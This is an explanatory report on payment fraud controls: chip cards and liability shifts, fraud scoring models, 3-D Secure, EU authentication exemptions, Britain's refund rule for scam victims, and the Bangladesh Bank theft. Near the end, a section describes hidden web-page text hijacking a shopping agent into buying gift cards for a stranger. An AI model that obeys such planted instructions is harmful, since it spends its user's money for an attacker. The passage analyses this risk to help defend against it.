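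Online fraud rates, which include phone and mail orders, rose on both single-message and dual-message networks between 2021 and 2023. By 2023 both rates were above Australia's 19.2 basis points and the European Economic Area's 10.3. The single-message rate rose by more than 10 basis points and overtook the dual-message rate for the first time. Merchants' online losses on single-message networks rose from 5.4 to 12.8 basis points, but these networks carried only 5 percent of online debit spending, so the increase in their fraud rate had little effect on the total. On dual-message networks, merchants' online losses rose by 1.1 basis points and cardholders' by 0.3, while issuers' fell by 0.1.

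### Did chips push thieves online?

The usual account is that chips solved counterfeiting and thieves moved to online shops. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), which covers both credit and debit cards, provides the best American evidence for it. Between 2015 and 2016, in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The remote fraud rate also rose, from 15.5 to 18.7 basis points, so growth in online shopping cannot explain the whole increase. But remote fraud grew by $1.17 billion while in-person fraud fell by only $0.77 billion, so unless thieves stole more after they moved, something else was also raising remote fraud.

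The debit data offer weaker evidence that chip cards pushed fraud online. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that the online debit fraud rate on dual-message networks rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before chips could have had much effect, and by less than 2 basis points over the next two years. On single-message networks, the increase also slowed after the shift. Thieves may have moved online mainly with stolen credit card numbers, which these data leave out.

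Hayashi offers two reasons why the United States avoided the surge in online fraud seen in other countries. American shops and banks already had tools against online fraud in 2015 because Americans were buying so much online. Thieves also had less reason to move online because in-person card fraud remained fairly easy.

A change in where people shop can raise the overall fraud rate even if thieves do nothing different. On dual-message networks, online purchases grew from 33 percent of debit spending in 2011 to 61 percent in 2021. If the fraud rate had stayed at 10 basis points in person and 17 online, the average would still have risen from 12.3 to 14.3 basis points.

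### Stripes and missing PINs

Continued use of the magnetic stripe probably explains much of the remaining counterfeit fraud. Criminals fit hidden readers to cash machines and fuel pumps, copy the stripes, and make cards with deliberately damaged chips so that terminals read the stripe instead. If stripe payments made up a tenth of in-person spending and accounted for all counterfeit fraud, an average rate of 8 basis points across in-person spending would mean 80 basis points, or 0.8 percent, on stripe payments.

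Other countries had the same problem. Australia's networks shifted liability in shops in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to accept chips. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that Australian counterfeiting rose after the shift and did not fall sharply until 2017. In the Netherlands, which kept stripe terminals longer than most of its neighbours, losses from copied cards rose from €2.5 million in 2005 to nearly €40 million in 2011. Hayashi and her colleagues found in 2018 that American gas stations had more fraud chargebacks after October 2015, even though the new rule did not yet apply to them. The evidence that thieves moved to the remaining stripe readers is therefore stronger than the American evidence that they moved online.

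The lack of PINs is a better explanation for the rise in fraud with lost and stolen cards. American credit cards and dual-message debit cards generally used chips with signatures, and the networks dropped the signature requirement in 2018. Some single-message networks also began to allow small purchases without a PIN. Gerdes and colleagues found that in 2015 fraud made up 3.99 basis points of in-person payments and cash withdrawals made with a PIN, and 12.78 of in-person payments made without one. Cash withdrawals differ from shop purchases, so the PIN may not explain the whole gap. Britain's experience is also consistent with this explanation. Its losses from lost and stolen cards more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and King notes that more purchases there no longer required a PIN.

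### What a liability rule buys

A liability rule makes people invest in the safeguard it names. American merchants bought chip terminals because that removed their liability for counterfeit cards. Visa's rule gave them no similar reason to ask for a PIN. Sullivan had warned in 2013 that keeping magnetic stripes and signatures would limit the benefit of chips. Suppose a rule made companies liable for their AI agents' purchases unless a person approved every order above $100. It would have a similar weakness, because attackers could avoid the approval step by placing orders for $99.

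The rule can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and prevents losses of *D* where someone installs it, but thieves make up a fraction *m* of those losses elsewhere. A party liable for the full loss will buy the safeguard if *C* < *D*. Society as a whole gains only if

*C* < (1 − *m*) · *D*.

A hypothetical shop pays $400 for a terminal and avoids $1,000 of fraud, so it comes out $600 ahead. If thieves then steal $700 more from other shops, total fraud falls by only $300, which is less than the terminal cost.

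The fraction *m* can fall as more places adopt the safeguard and thieves have fewer places to go, as happened in Britain after 2008. A terminal that at first only diverts thieves to another shop may later help stop them altogether. Early results can therefore understate the eventual benefit. Long exemptions delay that benefit, and American fuel pumps were exempt for five years after the rule took effect in shops.

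## Fraud scores and extra checks at checkout

Card chips don't protect online purchases, so the shop and the issuer have to judge from other evidence whether the buyer is the cardholder. Most use a statistical model that gives each payment a fraud score. They can then accept the payment, refuse it or demand more proof of identity.

### How a model scores a payment

A fraud score is an estimate of the probability that a thief is making a payment. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 orders, 200 of them from thieves. Before the shop knows anything else about an order, the odds of fraud are 200 to 99,800, or 1 to 499. If a new delivery address is ten times as common among thefts as among good orders, an order with a new address has odds of 10 to 499, or a probability of about 2 percent. If the buyer's device has also tried several different cards that day, and this is 20 times as common among thefts,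 the odds rise to 200 to 499, or a probability of about 29 percent.

Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the clues are unrelated, which is often false. A new address is weaker evidence of fraud in December, when people send presents. Real models therefore learn from past payments how the clues combine.

One of the first widely used models was Falcon, which the American company HNC Software introduced in September 1992. Falcon used a neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. According to a press release reproduced in *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud* (Strickland, 1993), card issuers ran Falcon on their own premises, and it compared each payment with the cardholder's buying habits and recent trends in fraud. Visa planned to add a separate score for risk at the merchant to every authorisation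 request on its network.

By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. *HNC Software and MasterCard to Use Neural Network Technology for Fraud Detection* (1998) describes plans for a model that would combine data on cardholders, merchants and locations.

Falcon is trained on data from more than 9,000 banks, which now contribute about 20 billion records a month, according to Siegel (2024), a machine-learning consultant. A bank must share its data to use the system. Pooling helps because fraud is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, training a model on 10,000 frauds requires about 10 million payments.

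Newer models learn from the raw sequence of payments. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model that combines consumer behaviour with network signals such as response codes. According to *CADENCE* (2026), Visa trained this model on six billion card transactions to predict the details of each cardholder's next purchase. Such a model can also recognise a purchase that doesn't fit the cardholder's history. *TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa's researchers, reports that a similar model detected anomalous payments significantly better than an existing production model.

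Stripe has trained a model on tens of billions of transactions and used it to detect card testing, in which thieves try many stolen numbers to learn which still work. Stripe's detection rate for these attacks on large businesses rose by 64 percent. Ant International's *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) adds links between accounts, which can expose a gang whose individual orders look normal. Adapting the model from one business to another gave results 34.5 percent better than training the same design from scratch, so a new shop can benefit from data on frauds that happened elsewhere.

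The amount of fraud these models have prevented is hard to estimate. *Infographic*, from FICO, which now owns Falcon, reports that losses on American credit cards fell from 18 basis points in 1992 to 5.2 in 2012. Siegel credits Falcon with a reduction of more than 70 percent, about the whole fall, but FICO attributes the fall to many factors. Losses might also have risen above their 1992 level without Falcon, so its effect could be smaller or larger than the fall.

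### Late complaints and missing outcomes

A model learns to detect fraud from past payments labeled as good or fraudulent. Most of these labels come from cardholders' complaints. A fraudulent payment looks like a good order until the cardholder notices it and the issuer files a chargeback, which can take weeks or months.

Suppose cardholders report only half of all thefts within a month. If the invented shop trains its model on last month's orders, 100 of the 200 thefts will be labeled "good", and the model will learn to score similar orders as safe. If the shop instead waits for the remaining complaints, the training data will not include the newest methods of theft.

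Complaints are also an imperfect record of fraud. Siegel explains that a reported payment is labeled as fraud in Falcon's data only if the cardholder formally certifies that it was fraudulent. People do this less often for small thefts, so the model is worse at catching them. He considers this tolerable because small thefts cost less. False claims cause the opposite error, since they lead to ordinary orders being labeled as fraud.

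When a shop refuses an order, it never learns whether the buyer was honest. In Falcon's data, a blocked payment generally counts as fraud unless the cardholder gets it approved. This works for banks because customers often call when their card stops working, but a customer refused by an online shop may buy elsewhere. If the shop counts that order as a theft it prevented, its next model will be more likely to refuse similar customers.

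One remedy is to accept a few of these orders at random. Suppose the shop would normally refuse 500 orders a month but lets 25 of them through. If 10 are thefts that cost $90 each and 15 are good orders that earn $30 each, the shop loses $450. It can then estimate that 40 percent of the orders it would normally refuse are thefts, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. After a year, when it has accepted 300 such orders, the error falls to about 3 points.

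Siegel writes that banks "can afford to learn the hard way" because a missed fraud costs them only money. He contrasts this with a self-driving car that runs a red light. The operator of an AI agent could let it make small purchases without approval to find out how often it buys the wrong thing, but it would not be sensible to find out the same way how often the agent deletes a company's only copy of its accounts.

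### When to refuse an order

Let *p* be the probability that an order is fraudulent, *m* the profit if it is good and *L* the loss if it is not. Refusing the order earns nothing. Accepting it earns, on average,

(1 − *p*) · *m* − *p* · *L*.

The shop should refuse when this is negative, which happens when

*p* > *m* / (*m* + *L*).

Suppose a $120 order contains goods that cost the shop $90, so *m* = $30 and *L* = $90. The cutoff is 30/120, or 25 percent. At that probability of fraud, the shop earns $90 from three good orders for every $90 it loses to a theft.

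In this example *m* + *L* is the price of the order, so the cutoff equals the shop's profit margin. A software seller with a 90 percent margin should accept an order that is 80 percent likely to be fraudulent, while a game console seller with a 5 percent margin should refuse any order that is more than 5 percent likely to be fraudulent. This is the arithmetic behind McKenzie's claim that high-margin sellers tolerate more fraud.

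Other costs also move the cutoff. A $15 chargeback fee raises *L* to $105 and lowers the cutoff to 22 percent. The card networks' limits on fraud also make accepting thefts more expensive, especially for the software seller. Refusing a good order (a false decline) can lose the shop a customer as well as a sale, which raises the cutoff. If an honest buyer would have placed five more $120 orders, *m* is $180 and the cutoff is 67 percent.

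An issuer that bears the loss itself has a much lower cutoff. On a $50 debit purchase, a large American bank can earn a fee of up to 24.5 cents. If it would lose the full $50 to a thief, its cutoff is 0.245/50.245, or about half a percent. A shop with a 25 percent margin would lose $12.50 of profit when the issuer refuses a good customer, but the issuer's cutoff does not account for this loss. The issuer has some reason to be more lenient, since a customer whose card is often declined may switch banks.

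The rule works only if the score is a real probability, so that about 25 of every 100 orders scored at 25 percent are fraudulent. Training can distort the scores. Because fraud is so rare, developers often train on every fraudulent order but only a small sample of good ones. If they keep 1 percent of the good orders, an order scored at 50 percent has only about a 1 percent chance of being fraudulent in the shop. A shop that didn't correct for this would refuse many good customers.

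### What an extra check changes

Suppose the shop's score flags 160 of its 200 thefts (80 percent) and 998 of its 99,800 good orders (1 percent). Because good orders are so much more common, they still make up 86 percent of the 1,158 flagged orders. The average probability of fraud among flagged orders is therefore 14 percent, below the 25 percent cutoff.

Refusing the whole group would therefore lose money. The shop could instead use step-up authentication, which demands an extra identity check only from risky buyers. Suppose this check stops 90 percent of the flagged thefts but causes 5 percent of the flagged good customers to give up:

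| Policy for flagged orders | Thefts stopped | Good orders lost | Fraud loss avoided | Profit forgone | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all | 160 | 998 | $14,400 | $29,940 | −$15,540 |
| Check all | 144 | about 50 | $12,960 | about $1,500 | about +$11,460 |

The extra check prevents slightly less fraud than refusing flagged orders, but it keeps nearly all of the good customers. Thieves still succeed with 56 orders, 40 that the score missed and 16 that passed the check, so fraud falls from 20 basis points of sales to 5.6.

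Fraud is so rare that even a very accurate model can wrongly flag almost one legitimate payment for every fraudulent one. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* reports that Stripe's model uses more than 1,000 signals for each payment and correctly judges 99.9 percent of legitimate payments. About one online payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, a million payments would include 1,000 fraudulent ones, and the model would mistake 999 legitimate ones for fraud.

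The same reasoning shows when to use a check for an individual order. Let *d* be the share of thefts that the check stops and *c* the share of good customers it drives away. Checking is better than accepting when

*p* · *d* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *c* · *m*,

and refusing is better than checking when

*p* · (1 − *d*) · *L* > (1 − *p*) · (1 − *c*) · *m*.

Given its figures, the shop should accept orders with a fraud probability below 1.8 percent, check those between 1.8 and 76 percent, and refuse the rest. Without the check, it had to accept orders below 25 percent and refuse those above. The calculation assumes that the check works equally well on every order, but the check would be less useful against a gang that could intercept the codes sent to customers' phones.

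Some checks also have a fixed cost. If reviewing an order takes $5 of an employee's time and the employee always reaches the right answer, the review pays for itself when *p* · *L* exceeds $5. That means *p* must be above 5.6 percent for the $120 order, but only above 0.56 percent for a $1,200 order with the same margin.

A firm that can review only a limited number of payments should therefore consider their value as well as their scores. Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore (2023), in *Value Detection Rate*, tested this at JPMorgan Chase by training a model on each of two public datasets. Across a wide range of inspection rates, ranking payments by probability of fraud multiplied by value caught more fraud by value than ranking by probability alone. Their measure doesn't account for the inconvenience to honest customers, so it helps a firm choose which payments to inspect but not how many.

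### 3-D Secure

An online shop can ask the card's issuer to check the buyer through 3-D Secure. The shop sends the issuer the amount of the order and details such as the buyer's device and delivery address. If the issuer considers the risk low, it can confirm the buyer's identity without asking the buyer for anything. Otherwise it asks the buyer for a code or for approval in its banking app. The issuer then returns a proof of the result, which the shop includes with its payment request.

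Because of the liability shift, the 16 thieves who pass the check in the invented example would generally cost the issuer $120 each, or $1,920 in total. The shop would keep the payments and earn its usual $30 on each order.

When the issuer pays for fraud, it has a good reason to check carefully, but the shop no longer has a reason to refuse an order it strongly suspects is fraudulent. Visa's monitoring programme partly corrects this by counting fraud the issuer pays for. The issuer, however, does not bear the shop's lost profit when an honest buyer gives up.

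### Europe's rule and its exemptions

European law requires an extra check by default, known as strong customer authentication. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, sets out the details. The check must use at least two of three independent elements: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

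For an online payment, the check must produce a code that works only once and only for the amount and payee the customer saw. A thief who captures the code for a €40 book cannot use it to buy a €900 laptop. The code does not protect a customer who is tricked by a criminal into approving the payment, and approval prompts for AI agents that browse the web have a similar weakness.

The European Commission writes in the regulation's recitals that online payments need a balance between security and ease of use. The regulation therefore lets payment providers skip the extra check in certain cases, including some payments of up to €30, payments to sellers on a list the customer has approved, and later payments in a series with the same amount and payee.

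The most interesting exemption depends on how well a provider controls fraud. A provider that calculates a risk score for each payment may skip the check on low-risk payments up to a limit. The limit depends on its overall fraud rate:

| Largest payment without the check | Maximum fraud rate for online card payments | Maximum fraud rate for online bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
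| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider must also look for warning signs in each payment, such as unusual spending, malware or an abnormal location. If it finds any, it must use the check regardless of its fraud rate.

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of the same type over 90 days. Money the provider later recovers still counts as fraud. According to the European Banking Authority's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, providers must include payments of every size and cannot calculate a separate rate for small ones. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.10 percent may therefore use the exemption only up to €100, even if it has had no fraud on payments between €100 and €250.

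Suppose a provider handles €100 million of online card payments in 90 days. It may skip the check on payments up to €250 if fraud is at most €60,000. If fraud rises to €70,000, the provider must immediately tell its regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate is above the limit for two quarters in a row, the provider loses the exemption for payments between €100 and €250. It keeps the exemption for smaller payments because €70,000 is below the €130,000 allowed for them. It can regain the exemption for the larger payments after one quarter with fraud at or below €60,000, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence.

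This lets providers that control fraud well offer an easier checkout, and makes those that let it rise check more payments. It also gives providers an incentive to underreport fraud, so the regulation requires yearly audits of their models and fraud rates. An outside auditor must do the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that.

The system needs a provider to handle enough payments for its fraud rate to be measured reliably. The highest tier allows a provider with €100 million of payments to have up to €10,000 of fraud. At the European average of €76 per fraudulent card payment, this is about 130 frauds, and chance alone would typically change that number by about 9 percent. A provider with only €1 million of payments could have no more than €100 of fraud, so a single €150 theft would put it over the limit.

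A similar rule could set how much an AI agent may spend without asking its user, with the limit rising as its measured rate of wrong purchases falls. That rate would also be hard to estimate for an agent that makes few purchases, and an agent's past record might not predict its error rate after a change of model.

### What the European fraud figures can tell

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives detailed figures on payments with and without the check. It puts fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, 17 percent more than in 2023. The fraud rate stayed at about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments.

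That rate is so low mainly because it includes bank transfers, which averaged more than €5,000 each and had a fraud rate of 0.001 percent. The rate for cards was 0.033 percent. For online and other remote card payments it was 0.091 percent, 13 times the rate for in-person card payments. A provider with the average remote rate would qualify only for the €100 exemption.

Within the area, card payments without the check had twice the fraud rate of those with it. Providers do not choose which payments to check at random, so this difference does not show that the check halves fraud. Suppose a provider exempts a million low-risk payments, of which 500 are thefts, and checks 100,000 high-risk ones, of which 1,000 are attempted thefts. If the check stops 90 percent of those attempts, 100 thefts still succeed, and the fraud rate on checked payments is 0.1 percent, twice the 0.05 percent on exempt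 ones.

The EBA and ECB found more fraud on checked bank transfers than on exempt ones. They explain that providers tend to check larger and riskier transfers. Many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems, which offer thieves few opportunities.

For cards, payments without the check include contactless purchases in shops, which have very little fraud, so the gap between checked and unchecked payments may be wider online. But thieves also look for payments they expect to be exempt. If the check only drives thieves to exempt payments, as chip terminals can drive them to shops that still read magnetic stripes, the gap overstates how much fraud the check prevents.

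Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient's payment provider was outside the area than when the payment was domestic (EBA, 2025). The check is not compulsory outside the area, and the EBA presented this gap as confirmation that the requirement helps. The requirement probably helps, but it cannot explain the whole gap. Even among payments that passed the check, those going outside the area had much higher fraud rates. Payments between countries within the area also had more fraud than domestic ones, although the same rule applies to both.

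A provider could measure the effect of the check much better by randomly choosing which payments with similar scores to check. The difference in fraud would then be due to the check, at least for that provider's customers. This experiment still wouldn't count fraud by thieves who moved to another provider. The provider would also have to pay for the extra fraud on the unchecked payments, because providers that use an exemption are liable for unauthorised payments.

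The check may also affect who pays for the fraud that remains. European customers bore 38 percent of card fraud losses in 2024. In Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania they often bore more than 70 percent, while in Ireland providers covered over 80 percent. The EBA and ECB suggest that some countries interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" in ways that leave customers with more of the loss. They also suggest that some providers may treat every bank transfer that passed the check as authorised by the customer. British banks once used the PIN in much the same way when customers complained of phantom withdrawals.

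## Britain's refunds for customers tricked into paying

Identity checks do little against a criminal who persuades the real customer to send the money. Suppose a man phones a customer, says he works in her bank's fraud department and tells her to move £5,000 to a "safe account" before thieves can take it. The bank correctly identifies her by her own password and phone, and she approves the exact amount and payee shown on her screen.

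This is authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The payment is "authorised" because the customer approved it, and "push" because her bank sends the money without a request from a merchant. APP fraud also includes payments for goods that do not exist, fake investments, and loans to an online "partner" who is really a criminal.

### Why the customer used to pay

British and EU law generally made banks refund payments that customers had not authorised. A customer who approved a payment had no such protection, even if a criminal had lied to her about its purpose. Bank transfers have no equivalent of the chargeback, and criminals quickly move the money to other accounts. The British banks that sent the money still recover only 16 percent of the value of refundable claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British regulator commissioned.

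In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85 percent of fraud losses on bank transfers in 2024, more than twice their share of card fraud losses. The EBA attributes the high share mainly to scams in which customers made the transfers themselves. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* adds that these scams accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent transfers.

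Many large British banks already refunded some victims under a voluntary code. In 2023 they returned 68 percent of the money their customers lost to APP fraud. Firms outside the code, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee, returned 17 percent.

### The rule of October 2024

From 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory for customers tricked into sending money over Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant payment system. The Bank of England set similar rules for CHAPS, which handles large same-day payments. The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and small charities. They do not cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or disputes with genuine sellers.

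The victim's bank must normally refund her within five business days and may deduct an excess of up to £100. It then recovers half the refund from the bank that received the money. In the "safe account" example, the customer would get £4,900 and each bank would pay £2,450.

Under the rules, customers should pay attention to relevant warnings, report a scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report. A bank can refuse a refund if the customer failed to do this through gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves from the scam.

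Banks must refund up to £85,000 per claim. The PSR had originally chosen £415,000, the most that Britain's financial ombudsman could award. The PSR's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) explains that a higher limit could endanger payment firms' finances and so hold back investment and competition. The change cut a small firm's half of the largest possible refund from £207,500 to £42,500. According to the PSR (2024), 99.8 percent of claims fall within the new limit. Rocio Concha of the consumer group Which? objected in Scottish Financial News' *PRS confirms £85,000 scam reimbursement limit* (2024) that the cut put everyone at greater risk of being targeted by criminals.

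### Why the receiving bank pays half

Criminals usually collect the money through mule accounts, which other people open for them or lend to them. The victim's bank can see that a payment is unusual for the victim, but only the receiving bank can see that the account is new, takes money from strangers and empties within minutes. Before the rule, the receiving bank generally didn't contribute to refunds, so catching mules didn't reduce what it spent on them.

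Supporters of the split have good evidence that receiving banks could do more. Plenitude Consulting reports that, before the rule, smaller firms had a rate of incoming fraud 41 times higher than the 14 largest banking groups. Frontier Economics found that most of the firms it studied had since improved their monitoring of incoming payments. One bank that already refunded its customers said that, without the rule, it would not have made major changes to its controls on mule accounts at that time.

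Splitting the loss can also discourage banks from preventing fraud. Suppose a bank could prevent £1,000 of fraud on its customers' outgoing payments by spending £600 on a new check. A bank that used to refund victims in full would have bought it. Under the rule, the bank would save only £500, which is less than the check costs. The receiving banks would save the other £500 without contributing to the check.

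### Refunds rose, but did losses fall?

In the 18 months to the end of March 2026, customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified for a refund. The PSR (2026) reports that banks returned 88 percent of the money lost in qualifying claims, or £316 million. The banks closed 82 percent of claims within five business days.

The 88 percent figure excludes claims that banks judged ineligible. Frontier Economics instead compared refunds with all confirmed losses to domestic APP fraud, including many payments to crypto exchanges. It found that the refunded share rose from 54 to 65 percent. The share at individual firms ranged from 21 to 94 percent, though differences in record-keeping explain some of that range.

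The figures for total losses seem to contradict one another. Frontier Economics estimated that losses over Faster Payments in the first year of the rule were 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. As a share of the money people sent, they fell from 1.8 to 1.2 basis points. But UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that APP losses rose 19 percent in 2025 to £576.4 million (Seers, Reuters, 2026). In the first half of 2026 they rose another 22 percent, to £316 million (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026).

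Much of the difference comes from when each source counts a scam. Frontier Economics counts it when the customer sends the money, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Victims of fake investments may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims in the 2025 figures probably concern payments made before the rule. Losses to investment scams rose 40 percent that year to £221.5 million, according to Payment Expert (2026). When Frontier Economics left out investment scams and counted the rest by claim date, its figures broadly matched UK Finance's.

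The evaluation counted only losses that victims reported within six months, so it cannot show whether investment scams have fallen. Late reporting explains rising losses less well as time passes. An investment scam reported in the first half of 2026, 18 months after it happened, would date from the second half of 2024, around the time the rule began.

### How much the rule contributed

APP fraud was already falling before October 2024. According to Plenitude Consulting, losses in the first half of that year were 18 percent lower than a year earlier. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reports that the number of cases fell by 20 percent across 2024. UK Finance attributed this fall to better detection and more aware customers.

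Some of this early fall may be due to the rule, because banks had known its final terms since December 2023 and could prepare. Frontier Economics therefore compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023 and left out the months between. This keeps the banks' preparations out of the "before" period, but it cannot separate their effect from a decline that would have happened anyway. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare.

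The best evidence that the rule had an effect is that fraud fell most at the firms that stood to lose the most from refunds. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud reduced them by 52 to 94 percent. The five with the lowest rates reduced them by at most 23 percent, and some made no progress. Firms with unusually bad figures in 2023 would probably have improved somewhat without the rule, since some still had basic controls to build. But several told Frontier Economics that they had invested because they now had to pay refunds. One said that its chief executive reviewed its fraud controls because of the prospect of refunds, and that its losses were about 50 percent below forecast.

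It is therefore likely that the rule reduced the fraud it covers, though nobody knows by how much. Its effect on fraud as a whole is more doubtful. Losses on payments abroad, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics gives these annual figures:

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in APP fraud | +73 |
| Assumed fall in scams not yet reported | +18 |
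| Rise in APP fraud on payments abroad | −39 |
| Payment firms' extra costs, apart from refunds | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | −4 to +8 |

The same calculation applies to a chip terminal that drives thieves to another shop. If the whole rise in foreign payments came from criminals avoiding the rule, they moved 43 percent of the £91 million of prevented fraud elsewhere. The remaining £52 million roughly equals what the firms spent.

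The table also leaves out the cost of delaying honest payments. Banks now hold more risky payments while they check them, and before the rule the PSR estimated that delays and other inconvenience would cost customers £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that cost leaves between a £29 million loss and a £2 million gain. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that people used Faster Payments less. It also argues that fraud would have grown without the rule, which would make the benefit larger than the table shows.

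Victims gained much more clearly. Frontier Economics estimates that refunding a larger share of losses is worth £39 million a year to victims, who also avoid another £34 million of losses that banks would not have refunded. The banks' total refund bill hardly changed because total losses fell as the share refunded rose.

### Carelessness and false claims

Critics warned that customers who expect a refund will take less care. Banks have rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of caution, and the PSR sees no sign that customers have become significantly less careful. The low rejection rate is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that the exception for lack of caution is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. One firm still used it to reject more than a quarter of claims.

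A better reason to doubt the warning, at least for the first year, is that few people knew about the rule. Only 24 percent of people in a January 2025 survey had heard of it, and people cannot rely on a refund they don't know about. Their behaviour could change as more of them learn about the rule.

Customers can also send money to a friend, claim it was a scam, and split the refund. Banks rejected 0.5 percent of claims by value for this reason. A few firms suspect that false claims have risen but lack the proof to reject them, so the true share of false claims is probably higher.

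### The companies that do not pay

Banks object most strongly to paying for scams that start on other companies' services. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports that 66 percent of APP cases begin online and 17 percent through phone networks. In older PSR data, calls and texts started only 12 percent of cases but accounted for 31 percent of the money lost, about the same share as online platforms.

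A social media company earns money when it sells an advertisement to a fake investment firm, but under the British rule it owes the victims no refund. It may be able to stop the scam more cheaply than a bank, which sees only a payment that its customer insists on making. UK Finance describes a trial in which sharing banks' intelligence with a major platform increased detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30 percent. UK Finance has an interest in making others pay, but the trial suggests that platforms could catch more of these scams. The PSR also wants technology and phone companies to do more, and plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

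### The EU's narrower refund

The EU has chosen a narrower refund but will make platforms pay in some cases. Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank must refund the full amount when a scammer poses as the customer's bank and the customer reports the fraud to both the bank and the police. This provision would cover the "safe account" victim but not someone who paid for a non-existent car. Purchase scams like the car sale make up 71 percent of British APP cases.

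An online platform will have to compensate a bank that refunded a victim if the platform failed to remove fraudulent content that somebody had reported to it. This gives platforms more reason to act on reports than to look for new scams, because they owe nothing until somebody reports one. Banks must also check that the payee's name matches the account number before any transfer. According to the law firm Freshfields, a bank that fails to do this owes a refund if the money goes to the wrong account.

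These rules do not yet apply. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted them on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) noted a few days later that the European Parliament's website still listed the Council's position as awaited. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after its official publication, so banks and platforms have until at least spring 2028 to comply.

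### A deceived agent with valid credentials

A hijacked AI agent, like a deceived customer, can make a payment that is formally authorised but does what an attacker intended. For example, a user might ask a shopping agent to buy a printer, but hidden text on a web page could make it use valid credentials to order £400 of gift cards for a stranger instead.

To detect deception, British payment providers check where the money is going and whether the payment fits the customer's habits, and they hold the payment if something looks wrong. A company that runs shopping agents could do the same with an order for gift cards sent to a new address.

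Asking the user to approve a payment may work better when an agent has been tricked than when a bank customer has. Bank staff who phone a scam victim often find that she believes the criminal, and they have to persuade her that it is a scam. The printer buyer has never heard from the attacker and would probably refuse the gift cards at once if the approval request showed that the agent was about to buy them.

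It is less clear that she would get a refund if nobody asked her to approve the payment. The British rule covers consumers tricked into authorising a payment, and here the criminal tricked only her software. Her claim might depend instead on the law about agents that exceed their instructions. The cost of such losses could also be harder to spread, because a phone scammer has to persuade each victim separately, while one hidden instruction could hijack many agents on the same day.

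## Bank-transfer and crypto thefts too large to absorb

Britain capped refunds at £85,000 per claim partly because larger ones could endanger small payment firms. Thieves who break into a bank or a crypto exchange can take hundreds or thousands of times that amount in a few hours. Central banks and the operators of large payment systems impose security rules on everyone who connects to the system and hold reserves large enough to cover the failure of its biggest members, rather than look for an affordable rate of such thefts.

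### The Bangladesh Bank theft

On the night of 4 February 2016, hackers used the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to send 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept a dollar account. The orders totalled $951 million and travelled over SWIFT, a network that carries payment messages between banks but holds no money. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer over this theft and other attacks.

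The hackers had stolen valid credentials, so the orders passed SWIFT's identity checks. The New York Fed first rejected the orders because they lacked details of the intermediary banks, so the hackers corrected and resent them. The Fed then paid five and held back the rest, partly by luck. The hackers had chosen a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" set off an alert because it was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions.

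| Orders | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $850 million | The New York Fed did not pay |
| 1, to Sri Lanka | $20 million | Banks returned the money |
| 4, to the Philippines | $81 million | About $15 million recovered, about $66 million lost |

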